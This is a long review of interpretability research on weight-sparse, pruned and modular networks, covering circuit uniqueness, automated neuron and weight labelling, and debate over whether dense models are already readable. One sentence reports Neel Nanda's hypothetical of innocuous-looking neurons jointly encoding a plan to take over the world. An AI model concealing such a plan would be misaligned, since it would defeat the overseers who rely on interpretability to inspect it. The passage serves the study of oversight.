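More than one circuit may pass even a perfect test of behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive or (⊕ in the toy network above). They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

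Each of these circuits also had many possible readings. Méloux and colleagues interpreted neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 1.5. Both readings fit every activation, and the choice between them affects how later neurons are read. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent readings, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of a single small network.

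These totals probably overstate the difficulty. Circuits were counted if they worked, even if they weren't minimal, so some of the 85 may be others with extra parts. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

The number of explanations rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. It fell as a network had to compute more functions at once, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

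It is unclear what this implies for weight-sparse language models. They have few connections and use them for many behaviours, which should reduce the number of alternative circuits, but they are also far larger than the networks in these experiments.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Sheng and Fu trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then repeatedly extracted circuits from the same model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap between repeated extractions was 0.78 to 0.80, so about nine of the ten groups were the same.

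In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77, so the high overlap is only weak evidence that the search finds the same mechanism each time. The order in which the search ranked the groups did agree more than chance would predict.

The choice of comparison can matter even more. Sheng and Fu found an overlap of 0.67 between the top ten attention heads of a dense model and those of a sparse one. But many heads had tied scores, and the program had broken the ties by taking heads in a fixed order. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers always report their extraction rule, their tie-breaking rule and a random baseline.

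The search still found nodes that matter for combining rules, even if another run might have returned a somewhat different set. Some proofs combined rules that the model could also apply separately, and the circuits for these proofs contained nodes that the circuits for the separate rules lacked. In the sparse model, ablating these extra nodes reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%.

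The reader's purpose determines whether it matters that several circuits fit. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Having two circuits would be just as harmless if they agreed on every input, and under every intervention the reader cares about. Drori's pronoun circuits agree on the prompts used for pruning but disagree on others, so they don't meet this condition.

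### Trusting the search or the test

A reader who trusts the test can accept that certain nodes can close a string by themselves, even without trusting the search. Concluding that the model closes strings *this way* requires a test that the search did not optimise, such as the same-gender prompts. Those prompts required no second model and no knowledge of how the search works, only a person who thought of the rival rule and wrote sentences that would expose it. People are more likely to miss a rival rule for complicated behaviour than for pronouns, and a rule that nobody thinks of will go untested.

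A reader who also wants to claim that nothing outside the circuit contributes has to trust the search too, unless the tests cover the nodes it left out. Necessity tests check those nodes only indirectly. Causal scrubbing does so properly, but the weight-sparse circuits published by Gao and colleagues don't fully pass it. For now, anyone who takes one of these circuits as the whole explanation is assuming that a tuned search missed nothing important.

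## Naming the parts with language models

Even a faithful circuit is a list of numbered units joined by weights. A reader needs names for the units, such as "quote detector" or "nesting depth", to say what the circuit does or predict how it will behave on new text. For example, Gao and colleagues' successful prediction about long nested lists depended on knowing that one channel holds an average, which can't be inferred from the channel's number.

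Researchers can name a dozen nodes by hand, but not a whole network. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need 25,600 hours to name them, which is nearly 13 working years. Most researchers therefore leave the naming to a language model, a practice called automated labelling.

### Scoring a label by what it predicts

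OpenAI tried automated labelling on GPT-2 XL in 2023, with GPT-4 as the labeller. For each neuron, the method had three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages with the neuron's activation written next to each token, and describes what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and guesses the neuron's activation on each token of some further passages.
3. A score measures how closely the guesses follow the real activations.

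Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that only about 1.7% of neurons, or roughly 5,200, counted as interpretable even by the project's most generous measure.

Huang and colleagues (2023) then gave the most confident of these labels two harder tests. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted its label and no other text, and whether intervening on the neuron changed the model's behaviour as the label implied. The labels had high error rates, and the interventions had little or none of the expected effect.

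A label can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron is active on "Monday" and "Friday" but on no other day, and its label is "days of the week". If the label is scored on a mixture of passages where the neuron is very active and passages picked at random, the first group mentions Monday or Friday and the second rarely mentions any day. The label predicts both groups well, although it is wrong for the other five days.

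In 2025 another group of researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the labelling scores could look as good as those for trained networks. Even an untrained network gives each token its own encoding, so a feature can respond consistently to one word and be easy to label. A good score may therefore reflect patterns in the text that the network never learned. The researchers recommended comparing such scores with those of an untrained network.

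Scores of this kind still support claims about sparse networks. In *Sparse Transformer*, GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used each description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron (half did). It was right 86.6% of the time, a relative improvement of 43% over its accuracy for a dense model that predicted text equally well. This implies an accuracy of about 61% for the dense model, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also examined 20 neurons themselves and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story. They attribute the results to the model's limit on how many neurons can be active at once, so the results are only indirect evidence about sparse weights. They also do not show whether the neurons' activity affects the model's output.

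### A small program for each weight

In their study of single weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid that last problem by testing each label on the damage that ablation does.

They first run the network twice on the same text, once intact and once with the chosen weight set to zero. At every token, they compare the two sets of predictions using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They then keep the tokens that together account for 90% of the total difference.

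The researchers give a language model, normally Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each of these tokens with eight tokens of context on either side. The model writes a one-line description and a short Python function that returns true or false for any position in any text. A single attempt is unreliable, so the researchers collect 100 functions per weight and keep the best one. Collecting more than 100 hardly improves the results. A network with 50,000 nonzero weights would require five million functions.

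Scoring a function f takes four measurements of the network's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

- L₀, with the network intact
- L∅, with the weight deleted everywhere
- L_f, with the weight restored only where f is true
- L_¬f, with the weight restored only where f is false

From these they calculate

recovery(f) = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)

inverse(f) = 1 − (L_¬f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)

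score(f) = min(recovery(f), 1 − inverse(f))

Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight works only in the places the function selects. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight works only in the other places. A good label has high recovery and low inverse, and the score is the worse of the two results.

For example, suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, and that the proposed function is true when the token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at those tokens brings the loss down to 2.3401, so recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.3408, so inverse is 1 − 0.0008/0.0010 = 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.8. The weight passes, because the threshold is 0.75. (These losses are made up, but Gao and colleagues' model does contain a weight with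 this label, and its recovery was 100% and its inverse 0%.)

A function that is always true would get a perfect score without describing anything, because its recovery would be 1 and its inverse 0. Functions may therefore be true at no more than half of all positions. A function that is true at a random half would recover about half the damage and leave the rest, scoring about 0.5, so a label is unlikely to reach 0.75 by chance.

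### How many weights got a verified label

The labeller sees only one slice of text. The researchers then test the winning function on a second slice, and again on ten more. They call a weight robustly interpretable if its average score on the ten slices reaches the threshold and is clearly higher than an uninterpretable weight's would be. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed each version of the test.

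| Network | Same text the labeller saw | One new slice | Robust, over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (children's stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (children's stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The other two differ in their training text as well as their sparsity, and short rules about tokens probably fit Python better than they fit general prose, because Python has fixed keywords and punctuation. All the rates are for weights in MLP layers, not attention.

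Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that stricter testing widens the gap between sparse and dense networks. The ratio between Drori's two models does grow, from 1.6 to 6.4, but the difference stays at about eight percentage points in every column. The ratio grows because stricter testing removes roughly the same number of labels from each model, and the dense model had fewer to begin with.

The scores are more stable in the sparse networks. When the researchers changed the test text, about 85 to 90% of the variation between weights' scores persisted in the sparse networks, compared with 47% in Pythia. Much of what looks interpretable in Pythia therefore depends on which test text the researchers used.

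The abstract also reports that 12 to 31% of weights have a single short description of what they are used for, but the body of the paper doesn't derive this range. Each end falls between the robust rate and the single-slice rate for one of the sparse models (12% lies between 9.6% and 17.2%, and 31% between 15.0% and 35.3%), so the range might come from a test of intermediate strictness. The robust rates are safer to rely on because the paper explains how they were derived.

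Weights with larger effects on the loss are easier to label. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose deletion changes the loss by at least 0.0001 are robustly interpretable. Dense models have very few weights with effects that large, and measurements of effects below about a millionth are mostly noise. Some of the gap between sparse and dense models could therefore arise because a dense network spreads its computation over so many weights that each has too little effect to test well. This can't be the whole explanation, since the sparse models also did better when the researchers compared weights with similar effects.

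Rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points between labellers (the others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o). That gap is twice the best robust rate, so a figure such as 15.0% depends on the labeller as well as the network. Stronger labellers got higher rates, but the order of the four networks stayed the same.

### A tested label and an untested name

A reader can accept a label that passed without trusting Gemini, because Gemini only proposes the function. Anyone can run that function, delete the weight and measure the four losses again. This is about as close as interpretability has come to the knot theorem in Duede's example, which a neural network suggested but whose proof didn't need the network.

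Unlike that proof, the test for a weight covers only a sample of one kind of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave open whether the labels hold on other kinds. They also report no results for an untrained network, the comparison that cast doubt on earlier scores. That comparison would probably matter less here, since a label has to account for a change in prediction error, not just a pattern of activity.

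The test also covers only the function, not its English name. Gemini gave one weight in Drori's dense model a name that translates as "conjunction suppression at boundary", but the function just checks whether the token is on a list that starts with a comma. The test doesn't show that the weight suppresses conjunctions. The typical function is two to four lines long, so a reader who knows some Python can ignore the name and read the code.

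Even the code describes only when the weight matters. A reader can't tell from the label for the "import" weight whether the weight makes a module name more likely after "import" or makes something else less likely. To find out, they would have to look at how the predictions change or follow the connection to the next unit.

Labels for several of a neuron's weights can together come closer to explaining it. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect speech verbs, because it is most active on words such as "said" and "whispered". But it is also strongly negative on "is" and "are", which the label "speech verbs" doesn't explain. The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights, and 66 of them had effects too small to measure. Of the other 20, six raise its activation at speech verbs, three lower it at verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. In these stories,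 "is" and "are" often come a word or two after punctuation, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim think this accounts for much of the negative activation.

This is a much better description than "speech verbs", but it includes labels that failed the test. For example, the label for a weight that lowers the activation at "would" and "could" had a recovery of just 0.27 and an inverse of 0.73. The researchers kept it because it fitted the roles of the neighbouring weights. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it relies again on the judgement that the test was meant to replace.

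The biggest limitation is that few of the sampled nonzero weights have a robust label. Even in the best of the four networks, 85% have none. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of a sparse network's parameters still have an explanation, because a weight of zero does nothing. But in a network with 99% of its weights at zero, that would be true even if none of the nonzero weights had a robust label.

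They regard their rates as a lower bound because the labels have to be Python functions of nearby tokens. Such a function can't express whether a phrase refers to a person, and it can't easily keep track of something over a long passage, so a weight with a clear role of either kind would count as uninterpretable. In Gao and colleagues' model, for example, one weight keeps the network from closing a string too early. Its best score was −0.98 when functions could use only the current token, because an opening quotation mark can look the same as a closing one. Its best score was 0.83 when functions could also use the previous eight tokens.

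A label may fail because of the labeller, the language it has to write in, or the weight itself, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The lower bound also applies only to how many weights are active under conditions that can be described. The share whose computation a person could explain might be smaller than the published rates.

### Whether ordinary networks were readable all along

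If a stronger labeller can raise the rates by up to 30 points, some of the apparent illegibility comes from the tools used to read the network. Cammarata, now a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, goes much further. In his essay, he proposes, as a working hypothesis, that ordinary dense networks are already readable neuron by neuron and that he and others had misread the evidence.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long cited it as a standard case of polysemanticity, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. People can find a theme to unite almost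 any two things, so it matters that the V-shape explanation also fits images other than cats and cars.

Many neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were hard to read, which Cammarata attributes to the network's design. When he retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer rose from almost none to 99 or 100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, smaller networks should instead pack unrelated concepts together.

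For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit counts neuron poles, where one pole is a neuron's positive activations and the other its negative ones. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

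Cammarata explains most apparent polysemanticity as a neuron starting with one pattern and gradually extending to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The blogger thezvi, who collected reactions to the essay, quotes a harder case from it, in which a neuron responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they also contained "pr" words.

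### What changed between 1.7% and 90%

As thezvi points out, the 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023 that the essay contrasts it with. The figures come from different networks and labellers, and they measure different things. The 2023 figure counts neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict closely from their labels, while the 2026 figure counts poles that the audit found had one main job. The "do it yourself" neuron would pass the newer test but could easily fail the older one if its label mentioned only "iy". A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one positive and one negative, can also count as two successes when poles are counted separately.

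A newer result removes one of these differences because it comes from the same network that yielded 1.7%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Sampling error is only about four points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

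Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, is also weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. He advises readers to treat the percentages as a rough guide.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that a list of labels could ever guarantee a complete picture. In an example that Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and the two labels would be correct without revealing the plan.

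Other researchers were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-wrote the 2023 critique of OpenAI's labels, called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure could be true even if Cammarata's estimate is right, because naming neurons one at a time doesn't explain how millions of them work together.

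### Testing the labels on a dense network

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts whose weights are not sparse in the sense used here. AI agents ran experiments on the model's neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. A second language model then predicted the neurons' behaviour from the descriptions alone.

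Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the label "American states" would still distinguish its passages from most random ones, so passages about Utah would be a harder test. The descriptions were also good enough to simulate strong activations token by token. Replacing an ablated neuron's activations with the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This is better evidence than the 95% accuracy because it measures the effect on the network's predictions, as the test for single weights does.

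Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons had either a single function or one function with a far larger causal effect than the others, but they accept that some are polysemantic. Their descriptions work best for strong activations, which they argue are the ones that matter. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

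inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this last test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons that a model needs falls as models grow, but the number rises. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Someone with a perfect label for every neuron would still have that many activations to take into account for one token. The post is the first from a new account and its authors have only announced their test of the 90% claim, so it qualifies the optimism about large models without refuting the labels.

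Findings from two other groups support a more modest version of Cammarata's view, one that doesn't require 90% of neurons to have one job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its ordinary MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate an MLP layer. Many transcoder features were copies of single neurons, and the strongest neuron activations were about as interpretable as transcoder features. The other features varied between training runs, but they included many interpretable concepts that the neurons lacked.

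### Better tools or sparser weights

These results weaken part of the case for sparse training. Gao and colleagues train sparse networks because they expect superposition to make dense ones unreadable. If most neurons in a dense network have one describable function, sparse training uses a lot of compute to solve a smaller problem than they thought. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 suggests that a network's design still affects how readable it is, but that ordinary improvements in architecture may be enough to make it readable.

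These results don't show that anyone can read a dense network without opaque tools. Goodfire's method relies on language models and AI agents to find the descriptions, and raising the figure for GPT-2 XL from 1.7% to 70% required modern ones. If Cammarata is right, a reader doesn't need a sparse autoencoder but depends more than before on automated labelling.

The two lines of work also label different parts of the network. A neuron in a dense network may combine thousands of small weights into one recognisable signal, so the neuron can be readable even when the individual weights are not. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's low rates for dense weights are therefore compatible with Goodfire's high rates for dense neurons. Sparse weights make it possible to label some of the connections as well, and a reader needs those labels to explain how a neuron gets its meaning.

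To separate the effect of the tools from the effect of training, researchers would have to apply the same strong labeller and ablation test to the neurons of a sparse and a dense network that predict text equally well. The closest comparison so far is in *Sparse Transformer*, where the sparse model scored 87% and the dense one about 61%. Its labeller was GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than the agents Goodfire used, and its score was based only on when neurons were active. A stronger labeller might raise both scores or close most of the gap.

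## Whether sparse or modular weights give simpler decisions

Good labels for a network's parts help less if every decision involves thousands of those parts. Researchers train sparse and modular networks partly in the hope that simpler connections will also lead to simpler decisions. Whether they do is a separate question from how easily people can name the parts.

### Separate groups and separate jobs

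A neural network can be modular in structure or in function. It is structurally modular if its units form groups with denser connections within groups than between them, a definition that *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) takes from network analysis. It is functionally modular if different groups do different jobs. Structural modularity doesn't guarantee functional modularity, because even unconnected groups could each do a share of every job. Understanding one job would then require examining every group.

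Researchers look for functional modules by comparing what units do. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), for instance, groups units with similar functions and then scores how cleanly the groups separate.

Some modular structure appears without special training. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks typically split into groups more cleanly than randomly initialised ones. But *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) included experiments on networks that could only memorise random data, and the results suggest that memorisation also promotes modularity. A network can apparently form groups even when its task has no natural parts to divide among them.

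### Scoring the split

Zhang scores structure by dividing a network's units into groups and adding up how much of each group's connection strength leaves the group:

cut = Σᵢ (weight of the connections that leave group i) / (total weight at the units of group i)

In a small example network, inputs x₁ and x₂ feed hidden units h₁ and h₂. The weights from x₁ to h₁ and from x₂ to h₂ are both 4, the weight from x₁ to h₂ is 1, and the weight from x₂ to h₁ is 0. One way to divide the network is to group x₁ with h₁ and x₂ with h₂. The total weight at each group's units is then 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, because the connection inside the group counts once at each end and the connection between groups counts once in each group. The normalized cut adds the fraction of each group's total that leaves the group, which gives 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22.

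A sparse graph is easier to split than a dense one, even if its weights are in random places. Zhang therefore compares each network with copies whose weights, including zeros, are shuffled. In the example, one shuffle gives both strong weights to x₁, and the best split into two pairs then has a cut of 1.0. The *modularity gap* is the average cut of the shuffled copies minus the cut of the real network. If this were the only copy, the gap would be 0.78.

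### A vision transformer with most of its weights removed

Zhang used this measure to ask whether weight pruning simplifies decisions in DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights, mostly with a method called Wanda, which removes weights whose size multiplied by the usual strength of their input is small. Pruning lowers accuracy, so Zhang then retrained the surviving weights for two passes through the training images. Because retraining alone can change a network, Zhang also retrained a copy of the dense model in the same way without pruning it.

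For each of 100 classes, Zhang ran a learned-mask search for a class circuit, which reproduces the model's own yes-or-no decisions about that class.

A circuit can always be smaller if it may disagree with its model more often. To compare circuits at equal fidelity, Zhang used Cohen's κ, which discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a circuit and its model agree on 85% of images and chance would give 50%, κ is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7. For each class, Zhang set the target at the lowest κ that any model's circuit had reached, then trimmed every circuit to the smallest size that met the target. The targets averaged 0.69.

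The table shows the models that Zhang retrained on the correct labels.

| Measure | Dense | Dense, retrained | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points above dense, in a separate comparison | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the surviving weights | 22.8% | not compared | 24.2% | 24.9% |
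| Nodes shared by nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | not compared | 0.184 | 0.197 |

The weights did become more modular. Zhang used 12 groups per block, so a gap of 1.03 means the share of connection strength leaving a group was on average about 9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies, compared with about 2 points lower in the dense model. Some of the increase may come from small groups of nodes that split off from the rest, because about 40% of the groups in the pruned models each contain less than 1% of a block's nodes, compared with 20% in the dense model.

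The circuits grew after pruning. In the dense model, a class circuit held 15% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. Zhang pruned to two levels with Wanda and retrained each pruned model in two ways. All four resulting models had larger circuits than the dense model, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points (roughly 420 to 620 nodes). Pruning to 70% added 0.58 points beyond the effect of retraining alone. Simply deleting the smallest weights enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points.

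Pruning also did not separate the circuits for different classes. If the groups of units had taken on different jobs, these circuits should share fewer nodes. In the dense model, the nodes that appear in at least 90% of the class circuits make up 2.66% of the network, about 14 times what random circuits would share. Relative to circuit size, this shared set stayed about the same at 70% sparsity and grew by about a tenth at 90%. Circuits for related classes overlap more than circuits for unrelated ones, and pruning did not change that difference.

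### How far to trust the circuit sizes

These comparisons are useful only if the circuits capture what each class depends on. Zhang tested this by pruning the dense model to 70% without retraining, then restoring only the deleted weights in one class's dense circuit. For American alligators, pruning cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring those weights brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring weights in the class's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the log probability of the correct class. Restoring as many weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes reversed at most 42%. This is good evidence for the dense circuits, but Zhang didn't test the circuits of pruned models this way.

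Circuit sizes depend heavily on the search. When Zhang quadrupled the penalty for keeping a node, dense circuits shrank from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%. When the search processed all images of the class before the others, the circuits of one 90%-pruned model were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's, compared with 1.46 points larger when the images were shuffled. Two searches that used the same order produced circuits with a Jaccard overlap of 0.65, which means about a fifth of the nodes in one would be missing from the other, so a reader could trust the size of such a circuit more than its list of nodes.

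The result also depends on Zhang's clamp against the normalisation loophole. Without the clamp, the pruned models' circuits looked slightly smaller than the dense model's, but the difference was within the margin of error. None of the settings Zhang tried clearly reduced circuit size. The safest reading is that pruning doesn't simplify these decisions, which matters more than the small increase in circuit size.

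The retrained dense model also shows that comparing a pruned model only with the original dense model can mislead. Zhang scored the neurons that matter most to each class by how well they distinguish it from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.853 in the original dense model and 0.791 after pruning to 70%, but retraining alone lowered it to 0.773, so the drop can't be attributed to pruning.

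### Why sparse language models may differ

Zhang's result seems to conflict with the finding of 16-fold smaller circuits in weight-sparse language models, but the two studies differ in what they counted, when the weights became sparse, and how hard the tasks were.

When Zhang counted weights instead of nodes, the pruned circuits were about 3 and 9 times smaller than the dense ones. But the pruned models had only 30% and 10% of their weights left, and their circuits used a slightly larger share of those weights than the dense circuits did of theirs. Counting only edges would therefore have shown a large gain in simplicity that came from deleting weights throughout the model. The language-model figure also counts edges, so a comparison in nodes at equal fidelity would show how much of the reduction remains.

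Researchers have only partly tested whether it matters when a network is made sparse. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparse connections, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Zhang has not tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. Yan and colleagues show that sparsity added after training can accompany small circuits. On models up to Qwen3.5-27B, their sparse factors matched transcoders on sufficiency and necessity while using fewer edges and units. But unlike pruning, their method creates new units, and they compared it mainly with other tools for analysing a dense model rather than with the model's own neurons.

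None of these studies tested the effect of task difficulty. Choosing between two ways to close a string is much easier than recognising an alligator among 1,000 possible classes, and the second task probably needs more than a dozen nodes. The vision models were also far less sparse than the language models, and at 90% sparsity they had already lost about 20 points of accuracy.

### Training a network to form modules

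If timing is the main reason, training that rewards modularity should do better than pruning. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) proposed an early version, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, in *Seeing is Believing*. In an ordinary network, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes, so nothing in training puts related neurons together. Liu and colleagues give every neuron a position in space and penalise long connections, which favours links between neighbours. On many simple tasks, the trained networks had visible modules that matched, for example, the parts of a formula. The main tool for reading these networks was a drawing of them. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* applies the same idea to networks that learn to make decisions by trial and error, and adds methods to extract the modules and work out what they do.

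Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reward modularity directly. They assign units to groups in advance, usually four, and add a term to training that favours a high value of

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

In the four-unit example above, C is 32/33, or about 0.97. With k groups chosen at random, C would be about 1/k. When Golechha and colleagues looked for two groups in an image network after ordinary training, the best split they found had a C of 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance.

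Their training did produce smaller circuits. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, circuits in the ordinary version had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular version. Unlike Zhang's weight counts, this difference can't be the result of deleted connections. The training discouraged only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters (under 0.4%), so the computation itself seems to have changed.

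The modules were no more specialised than arbitrary groups of units in an ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues tested this by switching off one group at a time, or all groups but one. In the modular image network, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but groups in the ordinary network also specialised in classes. In Gemma, a Google language model that they trained further on chemistry questions, neither the modular nor the ordinary version specialised much by topic, and the modular one performed worse. Zhang cites similar work by Béna and Goodman on toy networks with built-in modules, where specialisation appeared only when the modules were almost completely separate.

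GPT-2 was a partial exception. In the modular version, most predictions that a group could make correctly on its own could be made by only one or two groups, whereas in the ordinary version three or four groups could often each make the same prediction. But for about 80% of the text samples, no single group in the modular version could predict the answer, so a reader still couldn't study one group in isolation. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation may exist at a finer or coarser level than they examined.

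Switching groups on and off is easy to follow, but measuring the circuits required automated circuit discovery, a search that repeatedly removes edges that don't affect the result. This search took too much computation to run on the larger models, so the evidence for smaller circuits comes only from simple image networks.

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect less superposition in modular networks. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into n units grows roughly as e^(cn), where c depends on how far from perpendicular they may be. If c is 0.01, a layer of 1,000 units has room for about 22,000 directions, but four separate modules of 250 units have room for only about 50 in total. This limit applies only to concepts that each stay inside one module. They also propose using this result to make the search easier for sparse autoencoders, which would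 bring back an opaque tool.

### Cutting the links between tokens

A network can also become simpler in how it moves information, even if its weights stay dense. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a finished language model and train it further to use as few attention links as possible. Each link lets one token's position read from another's, so it is different from an edge in the sense of a nonzero weight. They add a gate to every possible link:

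probability that the link from j to i is open = S(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the query at position i, kⱼ is the key at position j, and S is a smooth function that turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target close to its original value.

Only 0.22% of GPT-2's links remained, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% of the links remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

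Draye and colleagues found circuits by using activation patching to rank attention heads by their effect on the answer, then keeping the highest-ranked heads until they accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right token. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse versions' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The reduction in heads is a better guide to simplicity than the reduction in links, because the training removed links everywhere but kept every head. Nodes are a better guide than weights in the pruned vision models for the same reason.

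This result also weakens the idea that sparsity has to be present from the beginning, since circuits shrank in both units and links even though sparsity came after ordinary training. The main difference from Zhang's experiment may be that the weights could adapt while links were being removed, whereas Zhang fixed which weights to remove before retraining. But the two studies also differ in the type of network, the tasks and what they made sparse.

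Ranking heads is transparent, but it doesn't show what information the heads carry. To find that out, Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2. Transcoders are learned replacement models, the kind of tool that sparse networks are supposed to make unnecessary. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse version carried most of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. Sparse attention also cut the time to analyse one prompt from hours to minutes. Training transcoders for OLMo took too much compute, so they remained the bottleneck even after the attention had been simplified.

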